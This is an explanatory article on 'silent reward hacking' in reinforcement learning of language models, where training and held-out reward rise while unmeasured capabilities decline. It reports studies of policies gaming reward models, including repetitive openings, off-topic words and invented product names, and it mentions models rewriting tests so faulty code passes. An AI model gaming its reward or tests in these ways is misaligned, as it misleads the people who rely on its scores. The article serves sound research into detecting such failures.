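# Silent reward hacking: how training and held-out reward can rise while unmeasured capabilities decline

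## What training reward and held-out reward measure

Silent reward hacking is a descriptive label for a failure in the reinforcement learning of language models. Developers train a model to earn a high score, called the reward, and track it on both the training prompts and held-out prompts that the model does not train on. Both rewards rise, but the model gets worse at something they don't measure. For example, its answers may become less varied, or it may stop recalling obscure facts.

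Developers first train a large language model to predict text, using a very large body of writing, and then usually train it on examples of the answers they want. Reinforcement learning tends to come last. Here the model writes its own answers, a scorer rates them, and the training program adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make highly rated answers more likely.

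Researchers call the model in this setting the policy. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) defines a policy π as a model that takes a prompt x and assigns a probability to every possible response y. The policy assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) in turn, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole response. The same prompt can therefore produce different responses on different tries, and training moves probability from some responses to others.

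### One step of training

Most published recipes follow the same loop. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it for a 32-billion-parameter model trained on competition mathematics. At each step, the program draws 512 prompts from the training set. The current policy samples 16 responses to each, called rollouts, for a total of 8,192. The scorer then gives every rollout a number, here 1 if the final answer is right and −1 if it is wrong.

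Next the program takes each rollout's reward, subtracts the average for all rollouts from the same prompt, and divides by their standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage. Suppose 4 of the 16 responses to a problem are right. The average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.87, so each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The program changes the weights so that tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens in the rest become less probable. A clipping rule removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than 28%, or to cut it by more than 20%, before the next batch. After 16 such updates the loop starts again with new prompts.

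A problem that the policy always or never solves contributes nothing at this stage, because every advantage in its group is zero. Yu and colleagues discard such problems and draw others until the batch is full.

The comparison within a group comes from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which many current recipes build on. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect and compares each response's reward with that estimate. Batch sizes vary widely. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used a standard batch of 48 prompts with 16 responses each, while the run in *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) used 384 prompts with 8 responses each, or 3,072 rollouts.

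### Reward models and verifiable rewards

The scorer is whatever assigns the reward, and two kinds dominate. A reward model is a network that developers train to predict which responses people prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes the procedure. Labelers saw between four and nine responses to one prompt and ranked them. The reward model reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, r(x, y), and its training fits those numbers to the rankings through the formula

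P(labeler prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability. Equal scores mean even odds; a lead of one point means a preference about 73% of the time. The fit is far from perfect, partly because people disagree. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and in a separate test reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside their training group with 69.6% accuracy. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, accordingly describes the reward model's score as a proxy, at best correlated with how useful a chatbot turns out to be.

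A verifiable reward replaces the learned reward model with a mechanical check. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open family of models, defines it as a fixed amount, set at 10, for a correct response and zero otherwise. The roughly 30,000 prompts were school and competition mathematics problems and instructions that include a constraint. For the mathematics problems, a program extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one. For the instructions, a small function tests whether the response meets the constraint. Even a simple check takes some preparation. Yu and colleagues had a language model rewrite their problems so that every answer is a whole number, since a program can easily misread a formula. One original answer was 11 − 2√6, and the rewritten problem asks for the sum of the three integers in it, 19.

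Developers increasingly use a third arrangement for open-ended tasks, which the first two don't fit well. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rubric-based rewards. A rubric splits quality into explicit criteria, another language model judges the response on each one, and a program combines the verdicts into one score. A single run can use several scorers. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on another open model family, describes training that combined mechanical checks with a judging model over about 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. The update step receives only the score, whichever scorer produced it.

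### The objective and the KL penalty

Training tries to raise the average reward. In symbols, the quantity is

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ], with x drawn from D and y drawn from π(· | x)

where D is the distribution of prompts and E stands for the expected value, the average one would reach with unlimited samples. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, J is simply the chance that a single response to a random prompt is right.

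Many recipes subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy as it stood when reinforcement learning began. The full objective is then to maximise

J(π) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from the reference model's. It is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over responses that the policy writes, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same. If the reference model splits its probability evenly between two responses and the policy gives them 80% and 20%, the divergence is 0.8 × ln(1.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.4), or about 0.19. The coefficient β is the amount of extra reward needed to offset each unit of divergence. *Tulu 3* tried values from 0.01 to 0.1 in its main experiments and settled on 0.05 for its 8-billion-parameter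 model.

The penalty dates from training with reward models. The InstructGPT developers added it to keep the policy from over-optimising the reward model. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) gives a more specific reason, which is that the penalty keeps the policy's responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. Many developers now omit it when they train with verifiable rewards. Yu and colleagues argue that the restriction is unnecessary because a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. Khatri and colleagues also train without it, as do some developers who rely on a judging model, for example in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026). Without the penalty, the objective is J alone, apart from details such as clipping.

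### Two estimates of one quantity

Computing J exactly would require scoring every possible response to every prompt, so developers estimate it by sampling a few responses from the policy for each of some prompts and averaging the scores. Training reward is this average over the prompts the policy trains on. Held-out reward uses the same scorer and differs only in its prompts, which developers draw from the same distribution but keep out of training.

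Khatri and colleagues withheld a random 1,000 of about 53,000 mathematics problems and trained on the rest. Every 100 steps, the policy answered each withheld problem 16 times, and the share of correct answers gave one point on the held-out curve. For a score between 0 and 1, an average over 1,000 random prompts has a standard error of at most 0.016, so a rise of several percentage points is unlikely to be luck. With 81 prompts, as in a small experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), the standard error can reach 0.056. Training reward requires no extra responses because the rollouts already exist, whereas each point on Khatri and colleagues' held-out curve required 16,000. This is one reason developers plot held-out reward less often.

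Held-out reward is used to detect overfitting. A policy that trains on the same prompts many times may learn those particular prompts, so that its training reward rises while its held-out reward lags behind. Yu and colleagues report that the final training reward in their runs often had little correlation with accuracy on their validation set, which they take as a sign of overfitting. How developers split the prompts also matters. OpenAI separated InstructGPT's prompts by user, so that no customer with prompts in the training set also had prompts in the validation or test set. If the held-out average keeps pace with the training average, that is good evidence that the gain in score carries over to new prompts of the same kind, but it does not test the scorer, which is the same for both.

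In practice the two logged numbers often differ in more than their prompts:

- In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* the training reward of models trained with the judge includes a penalty of up to 0.5 for responses longer than 4,096 tokens, and the validation score does not.
- The policy in *Interaction-as-a-Judge* samples freely during training, but for validation it always picks the most probable next token.
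- Khatri and colleagues, in their final recipe, stop training on any problem that the policy already solves at least 90% of the time. The training prompts that remain are harder on average than the held-out ones, which should pull the training average down.

For these reasons the direction of each curve is usually more informative than the gap between them.

### What a typical run logs

Developers monitor a training run using plots updated as it proceeds. TRL, a widely used open-source training library, records most of the quantities below by default, but held-out reward and benchmarks require separate evaluations. *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2025) is a practitioner's guide to interpreting these quantities.

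| Quantity | Purpose | Form of the logged number |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Shows whether the policy is learning to score higher | Average over rollouts |
| Spread of rewards | Shows whether rollouts still differ enough in score to learn from | Standard deviation |
| Held-out reward | Shows whether the gain carries over to unseen prompts | Average over prompts and responses |
| KL divergence | Shows how far the policy has moved from the reference model | Average |
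| Entropy | Shows how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens | Average over tokens |
| Clip fraction | Shows whether updates are too large | Share of tokens that the clipping rule affects |
| Response length | Gives early warning of padding, terseness or cut-off answers | Average, often with minimum and maximum |
| Benchmarks | Test named skills with questions from outside the training set | Average accuracy or score per test, sometimes averaged again over tests |

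Nearly everything here is an average. The exceptions are the spread of rewards and the extremes of length.

Entropy is low when the policy puts most of its probability on a few next tokens and high when it spreads the probability out. Plots usually show the average over all the tokens in the responses. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that a low value means the model's text is predictable to the model, which doesn't make the text correct. KL divergence may be missing from the plots. According to von Csefalvay, TRL logs it for GRPO runs only if β is above zero, so developers who drop the KL penalty won't see it unless they log it themselves.

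Benchmarks range from a single test to a broad suite. The suite for *Olmo 3* covers mathematics, reasoning, coding, instruction following, knowledge, chat and safety. Developers also use benchmark results to help decide which version of a model to release. The *Tulu 3* team evaluated checkpoints, or saved copies of the model, every 100 steps (every 40 for the larger model). They chose the final 8-billion-parameter model based on its results on a mathematics test and an instruction-following test.

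### What a healthy run looks like

Both rewards rise, quickly at first, and then level off. Khatri and colleagues found the shape regular enough to fit with a formula. If C is the computation spent so far, R₀ the held-out reward at the start and A the ceiling that the run approaches, then

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

where C_mid is the point at which half of the total gain has arrived and B controls how steep the climb is. They fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and it closely predicted the held-out reward over the next 50,000. Three repetitions of their recipe at a smaller scale put the ceiling within about 0.02 of one another. Scores on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics test from outside the training set, rose as well.

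Training and validation reward also follow similar curves with other scorers. In *PIPer* (2025), a judging model rated scripts that set up software environments. Both rewards rose together and then slowed, with only a small gap between them, and the developers saw no strong overfitting. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), validation curves behaved much like the training curves in runs with a reward model.

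The remaining plots have no single correct shape, and most advice on reading them is rule of thumb. Von Csefalvay regards a KL divergence that stays near zero as a sign that the policy is hardly learning, and one that grows without limit as runaway drift. Lambert says a very large value can also indicate a bug or a broken model. Yu and colleagues saw entropy fall fast in their first experiments, with some groups of responses becoming nearly identical. After they raised the upper clipping limit, entropy rose slowly. They found that a slow rise went with better results, while very high entropy often accompanied gibberish and repetition.

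Advice on response length depends on the task. Von Csefalvay would investigate any change of more than 30% in average length, because a policy can often get a higher score from a reward model by writing more. In mathematics, Yu and colleagues welcome longer responses because they leave room for more complex reasoning, and they consider it normal for length to stagnate or decline at times.

*Autorubric* describes a training run whose failure was visible in both the training and validation scores. The policy trained on 321 prompts, and a judging model scored its responses. The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass over the prompts to 0.825 in the third, then fell to 0.698 in the fifth. The validation score peaked at 0.795 at step 25 and fell to 0.629 by step 45. Entropy declined over the same period, while KL divergence stayed bounded and the responses followed the required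 format. The researchers reported the checkpoint from step 25.

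## What counts as silent reward hacking

The developers of *Autorubric* could tell that their run had gone wrong because both the training score and the validation score fell. Silent reward hacking leaves both curves looking healthy. A run counts as a case of it when all four of these conditions hold:

1. Training reward rises.
2. Held-out reward, from the same scorer, rises too.
3. A capability that the developers value but the reward does not score falls below its level before training.
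4. No metric that the developers watch signals the fall.

The level before training is the model's score when reinforcement learning began. Suppose a model correctly answers 40% of questions about obscure facts at that point, 46% halfway through the run and 43% at the end. The run doesn't count, despite the drop from its peak, because the model still recalls more than it did at the start. A final score of 34% would count if the test is large enough to rule out chance. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 2 percentage points, so a fall of 6 points is unlikely to be luck.

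"Silent reward hacking" isn't an established technical term. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) defines a related term for AI systems in general. A system is "evaluation-blind" if it is failing while every measurement in use gives a value that would be normal for a working system.

### Silence depends on the metrics

Bajaj defines silence using a function δ(s, M), where s is the system's state and M is the set of measurements in use. The function equals 1 if at least one measurement falls outside its normal range, and 0 otherwise. A failure is silent when δ is 0. Because the result depends on M, a failure that is silent for one team can be obvious to another that runs one more test on the same trained model. Bajaj cites a 2026 study of AI agents by Pandey in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluations while the diversity of outputs shrank by a factor of 6.5, a change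 that a team tracking only accuracy would have missed.

A measurement counts as a signal only if it leaves its normal range. Average entropy can decline in a run that developers consider successful, so a modest decline is weak evidence that the model's answers have become too alike. If entropy falls far below anything the developers have seen before and nobody opens the plot, they have missed a visible failure.

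Developers may call a run healthy after looking at very few curves. *Lecture 10*, from a course on post-training, discusses a GRPO run on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Over about a million episodes, the verifiable reward climbs, while the KL divergence rises and then fluctuates. The lecture calls this a healthy shape, which is a fair description of the two curves, but they could look much the same if the model had also lost some of its knowledge of obscure facts.

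Bajaj calls evaluation blindness incidental when an available measurement would reveal the failure but nobody has used it, and structural when no available measurement could reveal it. Loss of factual recall is incidental, because developers can ask the model the same questions before and after training. Bajaj's example of a measurement that developers may lack is reliable human judgment of quality, so a decline in something like literary merit is closer to structural.

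### How it differs from related failures

Overfitting, unlike silent reward hacking, shows up in the held-out curve. Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model in Linux privilege escalation, which means starting from an ordinary user account and gaining full control of the machine. They trained it with each of four rewards for 1,000 steps and tested it on 100 held-out runs every 100 steps. Success in training stayed high under all four rewards, but held-out success rose from 76% to a peak between steps 200 and 400 and then declined.

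| Reward | Held-out success at its peak | At step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining control only | 88% | 83% |
| With a bonus for fewer rounds of interaction | 90% | 75% |
| With a bonus for less computing time | 90% | 87% |
| With both bonuses | 87% | 79% |

Each percentage has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so only the 15-point decline is clearly larger than chance would produce. Picking the best of ten checkpoints also slightly inflates the peaks. Still, success fell from its peak in all four runs, which Normann and colleagues interpret as overfitting to the training scenarios. Three of the runs ended above 76%, so a developer who compared only their first and last checkpoints would have thought held-out success had risen. The failure still counts as visible because the full curve shows the decline, and developers watch held-out success.

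An overt exploit is visible in a single response. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a boat in a racing game that spun in circles to collect power-ups instead of following the course, a problem anyone watching could see. Similarly, when a language model rewrites a test so that its faulty code passes, the edit appears in its transcript.

A silent loss may not be visible in any single response. A joke can be good, and a reader will see a problem only after noticing that the model tells the same one every time. A wrong date looks like an ordinary mistake unless someone knows that the earlier model got it right. Developers can also miss exploits if they never read the responses. Hugging Face's TRL library can print samples during training, but *GRPO Trainer*, a page in its documentation, lists that option as off by default. A developer who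 does read the responses can spot an exploit from one transcript, but needs many responses or a comparison with the earlier model to spot a silent loss.

Silent reward hacking is a kind of over-optimisation. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, explains that optimising a proxy first improves the true objective and later makes it worse. The policy's proxy score keeps rising, even on validation data, but the proxy no longer matches the developers' goal. Lambert therefore calls over-optimisation a measurement problem, whereas overfitting is a generalisation problem. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the pattern by using a second reward model in place of human judges. Over-optimisation can be obvious, as in Lambert's example of a response that repeats the word "Javascript" again and again. It also includes declines from a peak that still leave the model better than it was before training. Silent reward hacking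 covers only declines that take a capability below its starting level while the metrics show no sign of a problem.

Forgetting is the loss of an old skill when a model trains on something new, whether or not the loss earns any reward. It also happens in supervised training, which has no reward. The four conditions don't include a cause, so unnoticed forgetting during reinforcement learning meets all of them.

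To tell whether the reward caused the decline, developers could rate each rollout for the capability and compare the ratings with the rewards within each group. For example, if rollouts that follow the requested format receive lower rewards than rollouts that ignore it, training is pushing the policy away from following it. If the rewards are the same either way, forgetting is the more likely explanation. The test works only for capabilities that the training prompts call on, and math problems may never require an obscure historical fact.

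### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse and colleagues offer what they describe as the first formal definition of reward hacking. They compare two reward functions over a set Π of policies. J₁(π) is the average reward that policy π earns under one function, and J₂(π) is its average under the other. The pair is hackable if Π contains two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

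Moving from π to π′ then raises one reward and lowers the other. If Π contains no such policies, the two reward functions are unhackable. The definition is symmetric, so it doesn't matter which function is the proxy and which is the developers' true goal.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns a reward of 1 and gives the owner 1 point. Cleaning the other two rooms earns no reward but gives the owner 2 points, so the pair is hackable. If the reward counts both the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, provided that the robot doesn't choose rooms at random. The kitchen is worth no more than either counted room, so leaving it out never gives a higher reward to a set of rooms that the owner values less.

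That protection disappears if the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, cleans the attic nine times in ten and never cleans the bedroom gets an average reward of 0.9 and gives the owner 1.9 points of value. A robot that cleans only the attic, every time, gets a higher reward of 1 but gives the owner only 1 point of value.

Language models are random in this sense, because they sample their responses. Skalse and colleagues prove that when Π contains every such policy, a pair of rewards is hackable unless one of them gives all policies the same average or the two rank all policies in the same order. The proof relies on average reward being a weighted sum. For a single prompt, the weights are the policy's probabilities. Outside those two exceptions, at least one shift of probability between responses raises J₁ and lowers J₂.

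Most silent cases satisfy the definition. Let π be the starting model, π′ the trained model, J₁ the training reward, and J₂ the score on the capability that declined. J₁ is higher for π′ than for π, and J₂ is lower, as the two inequalities require. If the capability test uses prompts that the reward never covers, the definition still applies once the environment includes both kinds of prompt.

Whether a run counts as silent reward hacking can change if J₂ stands for everything the developers value. A model that becomes much better at mathematics and slightly worse at recalling obscure facts may be more valuable overall. If so, training has raised both J₁ and J₂, and this pair of checkpoints is no evidence of hacking, even though one capability fell. The run counts as over-optimisation only with respect to factual recall.

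The definition can't account for variety if the score applies to one response at a time. Suppose a model knows two jokes, and its developers would rather it told each half the time than always told the same one. Under any score for individual jokes, the even mixture's average is halfway between the two jokes' scores, so it can't be higher than both. To reward variety, developers would have to score sets of responses. The inequalities would still make sense, but the proof would no longer apply, because the average score of a set isn't a weighted sum of the policy's probabilities.

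Almost every pair of rewards is hackable, so meeting the definition is also weak evidence about how often training causes harm. The theorem covers all possible policies, but a training run passes through only a small number of them. Skalse and colleagues show that non-trivial unhackable pairs exist for any finite set of policies. They describe their definitions as conservative and call for research into when a hackable proxy is safe under limited optimisation.

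### Whether "hacking" is the right word

Skalse and colleagues use "reward hacking" for any case in which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance by the true standard. The term applies even if the system uses no trick. A robot that cleans only the attic, and leaves the kitchen dirty because its reward omits it, is doing exactly what it is rewarded for. A language model that loses an unscored skill while its reward rises is a similar case.

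Lambert uses the term more narrowly, for models that exploit graders, test harnesses and tools rather than solve the task. By that standard, a model that solves more mathematics problems but forgets some obscure facts hasn't hacked its reward, because its answers are right and the checker marked them correctly. Fixing the checker wouldn't restore the lost facts, so calling this reward hacking could lead developers to look for a loophole that doesn't exist.

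The narrower usage is better when a skill has merely decayed, and "unmeasured regression" would be a more accurate name for that case. "Hacking" fits when losing the capability helped raise the reward, for instance when a policy drops all but one of several good answer styles because the scorer rates that one slightly higher. But developers usually discover the loss before they know its cause, so a single label for both cases is useful until someone has investigated.

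### Hard cases

Developers sometimes know about a loss and accept it. Lambert quotes the Qwen team's 2023 technical report, in which the team reported that direct preference optimisation, which trains on preference data without a separate reward model, improved human ratings but lowered benchmark results. The team had both sets of results, so the loss wasn't silent. Olmo 3's developers also knew about the trade-off when they chose a final model. They preferred a checkpoint with higher scores in mathematics, code and reasoning to others that did best on chat benchmarks judged by a language model. It isn't clear that chat quality fell below its starting level in that case.

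Reward hacking still counts as silent if developers expect a capability loss but never test for it. They don't know how large the loss is, and they have no metric that would show if it were worse than they assumed.

A software bug can also do damage while the curves look normal, and Bajaj describes one in TRL. During GRPO training, TRL may update the policy on rollouts that a slightly older version of the policy generated. To correct its estimate of the KL divergence, TRL weights each token by its current probability divided by its probability when it was sampled. According to Bajaj, under one setting TRL replaced these weights with their average over the whole response. If one token had become 50% more likely and another 50% less likely, both would have had a weight of 1 instead of 1.5 and 0.5. Bajaj reports that the loss, reward and benchmark scores all looked normal, and that a contributor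 found the error by comparing the code with a published specification.

The *Paper Index* in the documentation from Hugging Face, the company that maintains TRL, confirms that the correction exists and should use a separate ratio for each token, but it doesn't mention the bug. It credits the correction to DeepSeek-V3.2, whereas Bajaj refers to DeepSeek-V3, and it divides by the probability under the older policy, whereas Bajaj's formula uses the reference model.

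The bug would also have left many runs unaffected. In the documentation for version 1.6, the KL penalty and the correction are both off by default, and the weights are per token, so the bug would have affected only developers who changed all three settings. By version 1.10 the correction was on by default, but it still had no effect without the KL penalty.

Bajaj presents no curves from an affected run and names no capability that declined, so the case doesn't yet meet the definition. If a capability had declined, the run would fit all four conditions, but the cause might be the faulty update rather than the reward. Developers could check by repeating the run with corrected code. Bajaj calls this blindness structural, which seems too strong, since the same paper lists an audit of the per-token ratios as a way to detect the error.

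A capability can also disappear from a model's ordinary answers but return when the prompt asks for it. For example, a model that begins every story the same way may still write five different openings when asked for five. Whether a test shows a decline therefore depends on its prompts. The decline in default behaviour should count as a loss, because most users send ordinary prompts and get less variety than before. This loss is milder than losing the skill itself, because changing the prompt can undo it.

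To check whether the skill itself has survived, developers need to give the starting model the same help. Suppose the starting model scores 40% with an ordinary prompt and the trained model scores 30%. If a better prompt raises the trained model to 40% and the starting model to 50%, the trained model is still 10 points behind, even though it now matches the starting model's original score. If prompting fails to recover the skill, the result is harder to interpret, because an untried prompt might have worked.

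## Why held-out reward can rise while quality falls

When training reward and held-out reward rise together, it is easy to treat the agreement as if two separate measurements had confirmed that the model improved. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. Training reward and held-out reward average the same scorer's ratings over prompts from the same distribution D, so both estimate J, the policy's expected score.
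2. Both averages have risen by more than sampling error.
3. J has therefore risen, and the policy's responses to prompts of this kind now score higher on average.
4. The model is therefore better.

The first three steps are sound, apart from small differences in how developers log the two numbers. The conclusion also requires that J reflect everything the developers value. J is the average of r(x, y) over prompts from D and single responses from the policy, and each part of that definition leaves something unmeasured.

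### Three gaps in the expected score

The scorer, r, may omit or misjudge a quality, even if r is a mechanical check. Suppose a checker gives 1 point only if the right number appears between two answer tags. The starting model solves 40% of the problems but uses the tags half the time, whether or not it is right, so its reward is 0.20. After training, it always uses the tags but solves only 35% of the problems. Its reward rises to 0.35, with the same gain on unseen problems as on familiar ones. A checker that scored the final answer with or without tags would have shown a fall from 0.40 to 0.35.

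The prompts in D may never require the capability. If D contains only algebra problems, a policy can forget the name of a medieval bishop without losing any reward. A larger held-out set from D would reduce the sampling error in the estimate of J, but it wouldn't detect the loss because it would still contain only algebra problems.

The last gap, which the example of the two jokes illustrated, is that an average of scores for single responses does not reward variety across them. Suppose a model can answer a request with ten different poems, each of which scores 0.80. If it writes each poem a tenth of the time, its average score is 10 × 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.80. The average is also 0.80 if it always writes the same poem, or splits its responses among the ten in any other way, because the probabilities add up to 1.

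Suppose one of the ten poems scores 0.81 and the others still score 0.80. An even mixture earns 0.801 on average, while always writing the higher-scoring poem earns 0.81, the most that any policy choosing among the ten can earn. Switching from the mixture to that one poem raises reward, but someone who asks ten times now gets the same poem every time. This can happen even if the scorer is accurate, since the poems may deserve exactly these scores. If the policy also narrows to its highest-scoring response on unseen requests, held-out reward rises too.

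### Gold reward and proxy reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the best-known measurement of the effects of training against a flawed scorer. Tracking true quality throughout a training run would take a very large number of human ratings, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. It scored 100,000 pairs of responses, and the response with the higher score was always labeled as preferred. The researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against one proxy at a time, using PPO without a KL penalty, and scored its responses with both the proxy and the gold model.

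The gold reward rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting one, the gold reward followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where R is the change from the starting model's score, and α and β are constants fitted to the results. (This β has nothing to do with the coefficient of the KL penalty.) To find the peak, set the slope to zero:

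R′(d) = α − β log d − β = 0, so d* = exp(α/β − 1)

The second derivative is −β/d, which is negative for positive β, so the gold reward peaks at d*. Its peak value is β × d*. The gold reward returns to its starting level where log d = α/β. This point is e (about 2.72) times as far from the starting policy as the peak, or about 7.4 times as far in KL divergence, which is the square of d.

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the gold reward peaks at 1.36 when the KL divergence is 7.4 and returns to zero at 54.6. Between those points the policy is over-optimised but still better than the model it started from. The loss would be large enough to count as silent reward hacking only beyond 54.6, and a formula fitted to shorter runs may not hold that far out.

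The proxy reward keeps rising after the gold reward has peaked. It eventually grows roughly in proportion to d, although Gao and colleagues couldn't find a formula that fitted it well. A developer who can see only the proxy score therefore can't tell when the run has passed d*. The KL plot doesn't help either, because finding d* requires α and β, which have to be fitted to gold scores.

The proxies must have been systematically wrong about the responses that the policy moved towards, because random errors alone wouldn't produce this result. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold reward would rise more slowly than the proxy reward but would never fall.

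Proxies trained on more comparisons gave better gold scores and less over-optimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons they were hardly better than chance. Larger proxies also did better. A larger policy gained less from training than a smaller one, and its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence from the starting model. Like early stopping, a KL penalty ended the run closer to the starting model but did not improve the gold reward at any given KL divergence. The researchers warn that the result for the KL penalty may depend on their settings.

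The formula is empirical and can't be right near the starting policy, where its slope is infinite. The team had better support for a similar formula, d(α − βd), which describes the result of using the proxy to pick the best of n responses. They chose it using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

In the 2023 conference version, Gao and colleagues say that their method can give only a lower bound on over-optimisation. The gold model is also a reward model, so it probably makes some of the same errors as the proxies, and comparing them can't reveal errors they share. The experiment also leaves out any difference between what labelers choose and what people want.

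Later work found similar patterns with other methods and larger models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the RL formula to direct preference optimisation and similar methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of gold reward. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL divergence.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. In their mathematical model, the gain in gold reward can't exceed

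σ √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where σ is the spread of gold rewards, K the allowed KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, moving further from the starting model can't raise the ceiling. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, that happens at a divergence of about 13.3. Doubling the data moves the point by only 0.7 and raises the largest possible gain by less than 3%.

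The model assumes that a comparison carries no information about responses outside the data, but real reward models generalise to some extent. Still, the shape it predicts fitted the results well when Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They optimised by selecting or reweighting sampled responses, so they didn't test a full reinforcement learning run.

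### Counselling and creative writing

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) measured quality with outside benchmarks. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for 200 steps on each of two tasks. The first was writing a counsellor's next reply to a patient, with a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. The second was writing short stories, with a reward model trained on readers' preferences.

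The outside test for counselling was MindEval, in which one language model plays a patient and another rates the conversation from 1 to 6. For stories, it was EQ-Bench Creative Writing, which uses a language model's ratings to give a score out of 100. The researchers compared ordinary training with their own method, in which a separate language model reads 32 rollouts every five steps and looks for bad habits that the reward model appears to reward. It writes a penalty for what it finds, and a judge subtracts 0.5 from a rollout's reward for each penalty that applies.

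| Run | Average reward-model score, steps 150–200 | Best benchmark score | Benchmark score at step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 1.00 | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 0.92 | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories, reward model only | 12.19 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories, with penalties | 10.93 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

With the reward model alone, its score kept rising while scores on both benchmarks peaked and then fell. A developer choosing between the two runs by reward would have picked the worse one in both tasks.

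The policy's habits also carried over to new prompts. On 1,000 counselling conversations from outside the training data, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%. By the end of the other run, nearly every story for unseen prompts contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt had asked for. Held-out reward from the same reward model would probably have risen too, because the policy used the same tricks on training and held-out prompts.

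The repetition is also a real example of the poem problem. One reply that begins with "Okay" is harmless, and a reward model that rates one reply at a time cannot penalize it for resembling thousands of others. MindEval's criterion for natural language and freedom from repeated phrases fell from a peak of 3.29 to 2.52, while none of the other four criteria fell more than 0.25 from its peak.

In a further counselling run, Baldo and colleagues gave the reward model more context. The policy wrote up to four replies in one conversation, and the reward model scored each reply with the earlier ones included in its input. The MindEval score still rose and then declined. The reward model's input now showed repetition within a conversation but not across conversations.

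Retraining the reward model didn't solve the problem either. The researchers added about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000 or so, and the new pairs favoured replies without the known bad habits. The new reward model's accuracy on its own test set was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% for the original. A policy trained against it showed the same rise and decline on MindEval, but most of its bad habits were different. A reward model's accuracy on ordinary test pairs is weak evidence of how it will rate the unusual responses that a policy finds during training.

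The study's main weakness is that language models produced all the benchmark scores. Two more judge models from other developers rated the same counselling conversations, and their scores also fell, from 3.85 to 3.54 and from 3.90 to 3.36, but no people rated the conversations. Both declines are measured from a peak during training, so they clearly show over-optimisation but not necessarily silent reward hacking.

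### Following individual answers

In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) examined individual prompts rather than whole benchmarks. The policies were tiny by current standards, about the size of GPT-2, and were trained with a reward model on everyday requests to an assistant. Abahana compared each policy's answers to 64 prompts at neighbouring checkpoints and had two outside judges, a Claude model and an OpenAI model, rate each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 10.

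One prompt asked for advice about tax software. The earlier answer mentioned H&R Block and TurboTax, but the later one recommended two products that don't exist, "UberTax" and "LyftTax". The reward rose from −0.375 to −0.198, while the judges' ratings fell from 6 to 2 and from 7 to 4.

In the most aggressive run, which had no KL penalty, the reward rose and the Claude judge's rating fell in 37 of 256 item-level transitions, or 14.45%. Abahana classifies these as reward hacking. The other combinations were nearly as common:

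| | Judge's rating rose | Judge's rating fell |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rose | 26 | 37 |
| Reward fell | 30 | 27 |

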